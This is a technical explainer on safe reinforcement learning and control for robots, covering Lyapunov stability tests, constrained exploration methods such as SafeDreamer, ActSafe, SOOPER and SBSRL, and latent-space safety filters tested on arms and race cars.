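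On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 went out of control at high altitude and broke apart, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. An electrical disturbance had degraded the controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin into an inverted dive, but the adaptive controller then began to oscillate and prevented him from pulling out of the dive.

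In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight using a reconstructed controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, which reproduced most of the events but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof withstood the same fault. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

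That conclusion goes too far. The modern controller had a proof for the kind of fault they simulated, and they assumed that the electrical disturbance had caused an 80% loss. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) use reconstructed flight data to give a broader explanation. They found failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions, and they also blame oversights in the cockpit interface design. The adaptive controller contributed to the crash, but a proof about its gains would not have covered misleading instruments.

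### How a robot can enlarge its own region of attraction

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines the Lyapunov test with a learned model. It represents the robot's dynamics as the sum of a known approximate model and an unknown error, and estimates the error with a Gaussian process. After $n$ measurements, this statistical model gives a mean prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for every state and action, and the uncertainty is smaller near the data.

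The method relies on five assumptions:

- The sensors measure the full state, with limited noise.
- The dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the input causes at most a proportionally small change in the output.
- The true next state lies within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction for all states, actions and $n$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
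- Engineers supply a Lyapunov function.
- An initial policy already stabilises the robot in a small region around the target.

Nobody can test infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid. At each grid point it requires

$$v(\mu_n(x,u)) + L_v\beta_n\sigma_n(x,u) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\tau, \qquad u = \pi(x).$$

The left side is the greatest height the robot could plausibly have after the next step, where $L_v$ limits how steep the Lyapunov function is. The last term is a safety margin for the states between grid points. It grows with the grid spacing $\tau$ and with $L_{\Delta v}$, which limits how quickly the change in height can vary between states. If every grid point with $v(x) \le c$ passes, the set of all states with $v(x) \le c$ is a region of attraction with probability at least $1-\delta$.

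The robot then experiments inside the region. An exploratory action may take it uphill, as long as even the worst plausible next state remains inside. The algorithm chooses the permitted action whose outcome is most uncertain. The robot follows its current policy to the state where that action will be tried, takes the measurement and updates the model. With less uncertainty, more states pass the test, so the region can grow and allow experiments further from the target. In the scalar example, the robot would take a measurement at $x = 1$ once it can provably return from there.

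If an update shrinks the region, engineers can go back to the previous policy, whose guarantee still holds. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that finitely many measurements are enough to explore nearly everything that is safely reachable with the given Lyapunov function. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

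They tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover the rod once it tilted beyond a certain angle. The initial model assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the starting policy worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, a small neural-network policy had a much larger estimated region of attraction, which lay inside the true one. It also controlled the pendulum far better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

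The researchers used weaker error bounds in the experiment than the theorem requires, because the theoretical bounds were very conservative. They fixed $\beta_n$ at 2, which makes the test reliable at each state separately but not at all states at once. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) add in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step. That is easy in a simulator, but someone would have to place a real robot in each new state.

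Finding a Lyapunov function can be another obstacle. For mechanical systems the total energy is often a good candidate, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used the learned value function, which estimates the total future cost. Without discounting, the total future cost falls at every step by that step's cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it falls only if the current cost is more than $1-\gamma$ times the total. Learned value functions can have large errors, so each is only a candidate until it passes the grid test.

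### Planning for every plausible model

Another approach builds the uncertainty into a planner. Model predictive control, which TD-MPC2 uses, replans at every step. Robust model predictive control predicts a set of possible states at each future step and requires every state in the set to obey the constraints.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use a statistical model to calculate such sets with high probability. Every plan must also end in a terminal set, a region where the robot can remain safe, so the robot can finish the old plan if the planner finds no new one at the next step. The guarantee holds throughout learning, provided the error bounds are right. Koller and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, both much simpler than a robot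 arm with a camera.

The predicted sets can quickly become too large to be useful. In the scalar example with $a$ between 1.1 and 1.3, a robot that starts at the target and applies no correction could be up to 4.3 away after ten steps. If the planner accounts for the robot correcting errors along the way with a gain of 1.2, the predicted distance is at most 0.11. Many robust planners therefore add a simple feedback controller that keeps the robot close to the plan.

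Schoellig and colleagues use a simulated car on bumpy terrain to show how caution can reduce performance. A planner that ignored the model's uncertainty exceeded the speed limit. Leaving a margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations they observed but made the car perform worse on its task. Adding data from a part of the terrain the car had not seen before improved its performance, and it still obeyed the limit.

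Such margins are usually approximate. A Gaussian process predicts one step at a time, and planners often simplify how its errors combine over several steps. Schoellig and colleagues also warn that a wrong choice of kernel, the function that determines how the model generalises, can make its uncertainty estimates too small. Worst-case sets avoid some of these problems, but they are often hard to obtain or too conservative. Suitable terminal sets are also hard to construct, so engineers often replace them with backup controllers or constraints that the planner may violate with a penalty.

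### Why the proofs don't carry over to latent world models

A Dreamer-style robot with a camera violates several of these assumptions. It does not observe its full physical state, and a Lyapunov function defined on the latent state can decrease while the robot falls. In *Biased Dreams*, imagined rollouts seemed to drift from unfamiliar states back towards familiar ones. A stability test inside such a model could wrongly count this drift as a recovery.

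Contacts cause a different problem. If two grippers move down at half a metre per second, one slightly higher than the other, the higher one is still moving at full speed when the lower one hits the table and stops. A tiny difference in position has become a large difference in speed, so the Lipschitz constant is very large, or infinite if the table is perfectly rigid. The grid would have to be correspondingly fine.

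Even for smooth motion, nobody knows a reliable error bound for a large neural network. Ensemble disagreement can stay low when all the networks are wrong, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't fix that. In their 2026 theory, which concerns expected cost, Wendl and colleagues still assume known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. They model the dynamics in their experiments with neural networks, for which these constants are hard to establish.

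The grid would be too large for a robot arm anyway. With 100 points per dimension, the pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 points. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so it would need $10^{24}$ points, and more if the grid included objects the arm might touch.

Current research relaxes these requirements one at a time. Schoellig and colleagues describe networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, as well as software that generates a candidate neural-network Lyapunov function and then formally verifies it. Other researchers design recurrent networks in which two predictions that start slightly apart always converge. This property can support a stability proof, but such networks only suit systems in which small differences also shrink, such as an arm with a good position controller.

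Researchers have used Lyapunov functions to shape the reward for humanoids, so that moving towards a stable gait increases it. This may well improve training, but it doesn't prove stability, because a proof would require the Lyapunov function to decrease at every step and the reward only encourages that.

### What each family of methods guarantees

Schoellig and colleagues list typical guarantees for each family of learning methods, but the list is not exhaustive. Each guarantee depends on the assumptions in the middle column.

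| Family | What engineers must supply | Typical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Linear dynamics or suitable basis functions | Robust stability; constraints met in the worst case or with high probability |
| Neural-network dynamics model | Network design, possibly Lipschitz limits | Stability if those limits hold |
| Gaussian process | Kernel, prior mean and noise model | Constraints met with high probability; stability with suitable terminal sets |
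| Control directly from data | Linear dynamics or basis functions, and varied data | Stability; computable regions of attraction |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions | None of its own |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The same, with optional structure in the model | Safety through added Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, filters or soft cost limits |
| Imitation learning | An expert to copy | Constraints met despite copying errors, if margins or corrections allow for them |
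| Automatic controller tuning | A fixed controller structure | Whatever that structure guarantees |

In model-based reinforcement learning, guarantees of stable motion come from components that engineers add, not from learning the world model, and these components need trustworthy error bounds of their own. Schoellig and colleagues mention Dreamer and TD-MPC only briefly and give no separate guarantee for latent models. One open problem they list is how to keep learning on a changing robot without forgetting or losing the guarantees.

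## How can a robot explore within safety limits?

A robot whose motion is stable can still hit someone on the way to its target, so researchers also limit harm directly. They usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a safety budget $d$. The task is to find the policy that solves

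$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Some methods add up rewards and costs over a fixed number of steps, without a discount factor. Because rewards and costs are separate, engineers have to decide how much cost is acceptable, but not how many balls per minute are worth one collision.

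The CMDP restricts only the final policy, whereas safe exploration applies the budget to every policy the robot runs while learning.

### Why the Lagrangian method breaks the limit first

The standard way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price $\lambda$ on cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The price, called the multiplier, goes up when the robot exceeds its budget and down when it stays below:

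$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose an arm that works at speed $x$ earns $20x - x^2$ points per episode and incurs a cost of $2x$, with a budget of 10. At a multiplier of $\lambda$, the best speed is $10 - \lambda$ and the cost is $20 - 2\lambda$, so the arm meets its budget only once the multiplier reaches 5. If the multiplier starts at zero and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.05, the first policy has a cost of 20, twice the budget. After ten updates the cost is still 13.5, and it approaches 10 without falling below it.

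The problem extends beyond this example. As long as the multiplier never falls back to zero, it equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all the overruns so far. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the arm has to exceed its budget by a total of 100 points before the multiplier rises from 0 to 5. A larger step size reduces that total but can make the arm alternate between going over and under budget. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it is 10 points over, then 6 under, then 3.6 over. Starting the multiplier at 5 would avoid the overruns, but the engineers would have to know the right value in advance.

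The overruns do no physical damage if they happen only in a model. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses this update with a step size of 0.05 and takes the costs from imagined trajectories.

### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combines the Lagrangian method with DreamerV3. Its world model predicts cost as well as reward, and a second value function estimates future cost. One version trains the policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, and the Lagrange multiplier sets how much predicted cost counts against predicted reward.

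Two other versions plan at every step. The planner runs many action sequences through the world model and estimates each one's cost over a whole episode by multiplying its average cost per step by the episode's length. For example, a 15-step plan with a predicted cost of 0.03 would have an estimated cost of 2 over a 1,000-step episode. If enough sequences are within the cost budget, the planner keeps only those and favours the ones with the highest reward. Otherwise, it ignores reward and favours the sequences with the lowest cost.

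This estimate does not include hazards just beyond the end of the plan. One of the two planning versions therefore also subtracts the multiplier times the long-term cost when it ranks the sequences that passed.

SafeDreamer achieved "nearly zero-cost performance" on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with hazards to avoid, using either simple sensor readings or camera images alone. Cost here measures unsafe behaviour. This is a good result for the trained policies, but it provides little evidence about how safely the robot behaved during training. In the version that combines planning with a multiplier, which sets the penalty for unsafe behaviour, the multiplier depends on the costs of completed episodes, so the robot has to behave unsafely to some extent before the penalty increases.

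### ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use the world model's uncertainty to prevent overruns. A policy counts as safe only if it would stay within budget under every model that is consistent with the data:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of plausible models in episode $n$. At first the set is large, so few policies pass, and the best policy may not be among them. For example, a car might reach its goal fastest through a narrow gap between two obstacles, but while its steering is uncertain, some plausible model will predict a crash there. If the car always chose the most rewarding safe route, it might never learn enough about its steering to rule that model out.

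ActSafe therefore learns in two phases. In the first, the robot ignores the task and chooses the safe policy whose outcome is most uncertain. The data it collects shrink the set of plausible models, so more policies pass the safety check. In the second, the robot maximises reward among these policies.

The researchers prove that an idealised version stays within budget in every episode with high probability. They assume smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise, a Gaussian process model with valid error bounds, and at least one policy known to be safe before learning starts. They also prove that the robot finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding the safe set step by step. Their bound on the number of episodes this takes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound guarantees that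 learning eventually finishes, but it is no use for planning an experiment.

Using Gaussian process models, ActSafe received no penalties for unsafe behaviour while it explored a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored the uncertainty did receive penalties. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended up with a lower reward than the unsafe methods.

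For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of Dreamer-style models, so the proof no longer applies. An untrained network cannot predict danger, so they began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. On a robot like the A1, which acts 20 times a second, this would take almost three hours. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limit far less than its competitors on the standard navigation tasks. One competitor, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but behaved much less safely. The version of SafeDreamer that learns from imagined rollouts was generally worse than both on reward and safety. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe violated the limit only once.

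### FOSP

A robot can avoid an unsafe warm-up by learning from recorded data first. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) pretrains an agent similar to SafeDreamer on a fixed dataset and then fine-tunes it on the robot.

They consider a multiplier too weak for the pretraining, because it always leaves some chance of a violation and because costs are hard to estimate from a fixed dataset. Instead, they separate feasible states, from which the robot can continue with a predicted future cost of zero, from all other states. In feasible states, training maximises reward while keeping that predicted cost at zero. In the other states, training ignores reward and minimises cost so that the robot quickly returns to a feasible state. Another network estimates the probability that the robot will ever enter a forbidden state.

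Fine-tuning could quickly ruin this policy, so FOSP keeps it and trains a second policy alongside it. At each step, the software chooses randomly between the two policies' actions, with odds that depend on the pretrained value estimates. With a standard softmax, an action with a value of 10 would be chosen over one with a value of 9 about 73% of the time. The new policy can gain control gradually, but the robot carries out some of its untested actions from the start.

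On five simulated tasks with camera input, FOSP had almost no safety violations in either stage. Cao and colleagues also tested it on a physical Franka arm, which had to plan paths around unsafe regions. They report that it adapted safely to new arrangements in only a few trials, without a simulator. This is encouraging evidence that fine-tuning on hardware can work. However, FOSP learns which states are feasible from the same recorded data, so it may misclassify states in the new arrangements, and nothing limits safety violations while the robot discovers those errors.

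### SOOPER

SOOPER, a method Wendl and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, adds such a bound. The robot explores with a learning policy $\pi_n$ and switches to a fallback policy $\hat\pi$ before the expected cost can exceed the budget. The fallback is cautious and usually mediocre at the task. Engineers can train it in a simulator or on recorded data.

The set of plausible models in episode $n$ contains every model $f$ that lies close enough to the current prediction $\mu_n$:

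$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this same kind of error band for the pendulum. A model also has to have stayed inside the band in all earlier episodes.

For its safety check, the robot needs the highest cost the fallback could incur under any of these models. Searching through all of them would take too long, so SOOPER adds a penalty to the predicted cost instead:

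$$Q_{c,n}^{\hat\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_{\text{pess}}\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big]$$

This is the cost of taking action $a$ now and following the fallback from then on, plus a penalty for every step where the model is uncertain. Unlike the Lagrangian multiplier, $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ need not be learned from overruns. Wendl and colleagues derive a value large enough that the estimate is at least as high as the worst plausible cost.

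Before each action, SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost so far and compares the total with the budget:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_{c,n}^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

If the inequality holds, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Ignoring the discount factor, suppose the budget is 10, the arm has incurred 6 points so far, and the model predicts another 2.5. With a total uncertainty penalty of 1, the sum is 9.5 and the arm may go ahead. With a penalty of 2, the sum is 10.5 and the fallback takes over. If the robot later collects data that reduce the penalty from 2 to 1, it may take the action that the rule used to block.

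The figure of 10.5 is the cost of the proposed action, which the robot doesn't take. The fallback is still within the limit because the previous action passed the same test, which included the cost of handing over to the fallback immediately afterwards. The proof assumes that the fallback is within the limit at the start, and each permitted action keeps it there on average at the next step. This argument is repeated until the episode ends. The proof also requires the fallback to stay in control for the rest of the episode once it has taken over. The switching rule printed in the theorem doesn't mention this, so anyone implementing it should check the proof.

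### Imagined episodes that end at the handover

The learning policy trains in the world model, where it can try unsafe actions. An imagined episode ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the fallback. The policy then receives a final reward equal to what the fallback would earn from that point on under the least favourable plausible model.

Suppose one route earns 4 points before it triggers the fallback, which would earn 3 more, for a total of 7. A slower route that earns 9 without triggering the fallback is better, so the policy learns to take it. Because the ending already accounts for safety, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy with no multiplier. Without these endings, the policy receives no signal that it has triggered the fallback. In simulated tests with a cart-pole and a race car, the version without them continued to incur high costs, while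 the full method used the fallback less and less.

The policy also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states. This replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase, so the robot works on its task from the start. If the bonus is too small, the safe set stays too small, and if it is too large, the robot wastes time on irrelevant experiments.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It depends on the following assumptions:

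- The robot observes its full state, and the noise in its motion is independent at each step and Gaussian, with a fixed variance.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants.
- Rewards and costs are bounded and known. (The researchers outline an extension to learned rewards and costs, which needs similar assumptions about them.)
- The dynamics belong to a class of functions defined by a known, bounded kernel, with a known limit on their complexity.
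- The model is calibrated, which means that the true dynamics lie inside the band for all states, actions and episodes at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- The fallback stays within budget from the usual starting states under every model that is plausible before learning. It chooses its actions from a truncated Gaussian distribution, and from any state its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget.

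A second theorem bounds regret, the reward the robot misses by not following the best safe policy from the beginning. Over $N$ episodes, total regret grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the robot could learn about the dynamics from the data. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode approaches zero. This theorem also assumes that the best policy stays strictly below the budget and does not put all its probability on a single action.

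### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, with five random seeds each. They trained the fallback on altered dynamics, such as a simple race car model that ignores how the tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks, and none of the three competing methods did. On each task, its reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that stayed within budget.

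In simulation, the method also stayed within budget on a cart-pole task with camera images and came close to the best possible reward, using an image encoder that the researchers had trained beforehand. It remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, even though this violates the theorem's assumption about noise.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. After training, the car earned about twice as much reward as its fallback, and all the reported averages over five seeds stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. A repeat of the experiment used a fallback trained on real driving data instead of in a simulator, and SOOPER again improved while staying within the limit.

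This is strong evidence for the method because the learning took place on a fast, physical machine with delays. But the car could touch tyres and still meet the limit, because each collision is measured by the car's kinetic energy and a gentle bump adds little to the total. The car also drove in a bounded arena where a motion-capture system tracked it, which is much easier than relying on a camera to work around people.

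### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound on expected cost still permits rare accidents. Policy B in the earlier comparison met its budget but injured someone in one episode in 200. An ordinary episode can also go over budget by chance. In the worked example, the arm could take the permitted action and immediately incur 5 points, bringing its total to 11. The fallback would then take over, but it can't remove points already incurred.

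Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an injury worth 1,000 points counts as only 6.6 if it happens 500 steps into the episode, which is about eight seconds for the race car. The experiments avoid this problem by measuring the undiscounted cost, but that is not the quantity in the theorem. In simulation, the researchers averaged the undiscounted cost over 128 trajectories at a time.

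Calibration is harder to check. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, the penalty is close to zero. In the worked example, the sum would then be 8.5 and the arm would go ahead, even if the true remaining cost were 20. SOOPER's practical version uses such an ensemble, and Wendl and colleagues found its uncertainty estimates reliable on their tasks. This supports using the method on similar machines but doesn't show that the estimates are well calibrated in general.

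The constants matter too, because they determine how large the penalty has to be. The theorem uses

$$\lambda_{\text{pess}} = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar{C}$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's upper limit. Take seven state variables, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta_N = 2$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\bar{C} = 1$. The multiplier is then about 72,000, and a single step with a model uncertainty of just 0.0001 adds 7 points. With a budget of 10, the fallback would be in control almost all the time. When the researchers varied the penalty on the cart-pole task, higher values made compliance more reliable and lower values gave more reward. In practice, then, the penalty is a setting that engineers have to tune, and the theorem doesn't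 cover whatever value they choose below its own.

### Checking several models instead of adding a penalty

Vignola and colleagues argue that penalties like SOOPER's can be too conservative and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws $M$ models at random and requires the policy to stay within budget in each of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \ldots, M$$

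If $M$ is large enough, at least one sampled model is probably within a distance $\zeta$ of the truth, and the margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference. New data then narrow the band that contains all the samples.

The method also requires exploration: a policy must be expected to visit enough uncertain states, but is otherwise free to maximise reward. Exploration stops when no safe policy can meet this requirement, because there is then little left to learn. The threshold for how much uncertainty is enough still has to be tuned. On the simulated pendulum, setting it too high ended exploration early, and setting it too low slowed learning.

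SBSRL comes with a similar safety theorem, but the number of samples it requires can be enormous. In the formula

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the true dynamics may be from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required distance $\zeta$ shrinks. With $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 2$ and $\phi = 3$, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 samples, while one with seven needs about five quadrillion. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments and five neural networks in their hardware experiments.

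With 30 samples, SBSRL stayed within budget on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. The main experiments used a fast sampling scheme that the theory doesn't cover, but a separate test with the scheme from the proof also produced no violations. The researchers describe the neural-network version as a heuristic to which the theorems don't apply.

They tested that version on the same kind of race car used to test SOOPER, for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The cost budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on its initial policy and stayed within budget, while a version that used the average of the five cost estimates had higher costs. In simulation, SBSRL also earned more reward than SOOPER on the tasks they tested, over 25 runs each, but the two methods have not been compared on hardware.

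SBSRL checks a policy before the episode and then runs it to the end, while SOOPER tracks the actual cost and can switch to a fallback policy partway through. Being able to switch seems preferable on a machine that might have an unlucky start, but SBSRL needs no separate fallback policy while it runs.

### Can a robot start without any knowledge?

All of these guarantees must start from something already known to be safe. If a robot has two possible commands and no information about either, the first might be harmless and the second might swing the arm into a person, or the reverse. Nothing the robot has observed distinguishes these cases, so whichever command it tries first could injure someone. Doing nothing is also a command, and an arm with its motors off may fall. For this reason, Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed.

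The usual reply is that engineers are rarely so ignorant. Simulators, demonstrations and existing controllers all rule out some of the dangerous possibilities, as they did in these experiments:

| Experiment | What the robot had before safe learning began |
|---|---|
| ActSafe, simulated camera tasks | 200,000 steps of its own data, collected without a penalty for unsafe behaviour |
| FOSP, Franka arm | A policy and world model trained on recorded data |
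| SOOPER, simulated navigation | A policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions |
| SOOPER, race car | A policy from a physics simulator or from 25,000 real transitions |
| SBSRL, race car | A model and policy trained on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but mediocre policy |

The reply is convincing only if the knowledge is specific enough. In the earlier example with one unknown number, no single gain kept the system stable for every possible value once the range was too wide. Similarly, if a simulator's possible error is too large, no policy is safe under all the models that error allows. If engineers assumed a smaller error just so that some policy would pass, the guarantee would rest on a false assumption.

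Prior knowledge also speeds up learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a simulated navigation task and compared several ways to start. A policy that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. One that started pretrained, with simple braking as its fallback, met the cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback kept heading for the goal.

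Braking is a reasonable fallback for a small wheeled robot, which is usually safe once it has stopped. A humanoid in mid-stride needs a fallback that can finish the step and regain balance from whatever posture the learning policy has left it in. A controller that has kept a humanoid walking safely for months may never have had to recover from that posture, so its record is not evidence that it can.

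## Can a safety filter be trusted when the world model is wrong?

SOOPER switches to its fallback when the expected cost of an episode might exceed the budget. A safety filter usually enforces a stricter rule, which must hold at every step. The filter checks each proposed action regardless of its source, so engineers can use the same filter for a half-trained network or a human operator. But it has to predict what an action will lead to, and its predictions are only as good as its model.

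### What different filters check

In the earlier braking example, an arm 5 centimetres from a person's head had not touched anyone but could no longer stop in time. A filter has to step in before the robot reaches such a state, and there are four common ways to work out when.

| Filter | What it checks | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Could this action lead to breaking a rule written in logic? | The rule, and a simplified model of everything that could break it |
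| Control barrier function | Does this action use up the safety margin too fast? | The dynamics, and a margin function that the motors can always respect |
| Predictive safety filter | Is there still a safe plan after this action? | A model with error bounds, a region where the robot can stay safe, and time to plan at each step |
| Reachability | Can the robot still avoid failure after this action? | The dynamics and a definition of failure |

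Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. A shield's rule can depend on earlier events, as in "once someone opens the gate, the arm must not move until the gate closes". Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) explain in *RECREG* that software derives a classical shield from the rule and a simplified model, so the shield is correct if the model is. Engineers usually make that model pessimistic, which limits classical shields to known environments or simple rules.

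A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive while the robot is safe and negative once it is not. In discrete time, a common condition is

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1,$$

so each step may use up at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining margin. Suppose a gripper is 20 centimetres from a forbidden zone, receives a new speed ten times a second, and has $\kappa = 0.2$. It may move at most 4 centimetres closer in the next step, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1 metre per second to 0.4. At 10 centimetres the limit is 0.2. As *CBF-RL* (2025) describes, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

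This example assumes that the gripper can change speed instantly. For the braking arm, distance alone would be a bad choice of $h$, because the arm could be moving too fast to stop in the last few centimetres. Subtracting the braking distance from the distance to the head fixes this. At 1 metre per second and 5 centimetres from the head, $h$ is −5 centimetres.

A predictive safety filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, obeys every constraint and ends somewhere the robot can remain safe. If it finds none, the robot continues with the plan from the previous step, as in the method of Koller and colleagues.

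Reachability analysis does this work in advance. Let $l(z)$ be the safety margin in state $z$, which is negative if the robot has failed. The value $V$ then satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big(l(z),\; \max_a V(z_{\text{next}})\Big).$$

$V(z)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does everything it can to avoid failure. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 10 centimetres to stop. When it is 30 centimetres from the head, $V$ is 20 centimetres. At 5 centimetres, $V$ is −5 centimetres, although the current margin $l$ is still positive. $V$ depends only on the worst moment, whereas an ordinary value function adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for a terrible one.

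The filter applies a simple switching rule:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(z_t) & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1}) > \delta \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted state after the task policy's action, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ chooses the action with the highest $V$, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for errors.

The classical way to compute $V$ uses a grid of states, which is hopeless for a robot with a camera. Researchers therefore train a network to estimate it, using a discounted version of the recursion:

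$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z) + \gamma \min\Big(l(z),\; \max_a V(z_{\text{next}})\Big)$$

Discounting guarantees a unique solution, but it can hide a distant failure. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. $V$ is then $1 - 2\gamma^k$ at $k$ steps before the failure. With $\gamma = 0.85$, $V$ is negative only in the last four steps, so the filter would treat earlier states as safe even though failure is unavoidable from them too. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, it is negative for about the last 6,900 steps. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) raised $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training on their manipulation tasks.

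### Learning to prevent a spill

People can easily see that a bag of sweets has spilled, but writing an equation that predicts when it will spill is very hard. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both the definition of failure and its dynamics from data. They train a world model on recorded movements, label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier to learn $l(z)$ from the latent states. They then freeze the world model and use reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts to find $V$ and the safe policy, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills while it learns to avoid them.

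The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car, for which they could compute whether a collision was avoidable. Using camera images and the car's heading, the filter avoided a collision from 240 of 250 starting states where it was possible to do so. A filter trained with the exact state and dynamics avoided a collision from 246.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, $V$ indicated the problem at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected it only at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. Another filter, based on estimated risk, failed in 28% of trials. With a stricter risk limit, it failed in 22% but left 70% of the tasks unfinished.

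The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 trajectories of random actions, 150 clean lifts and 150 spills. To get a policy that would reliably spill, the researchers trained one on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing fell out. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles from an open bag in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled in four, and three of those spills were of a single Skittle. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 lifts with or without the filter, so the filter does not seem overly cautious.

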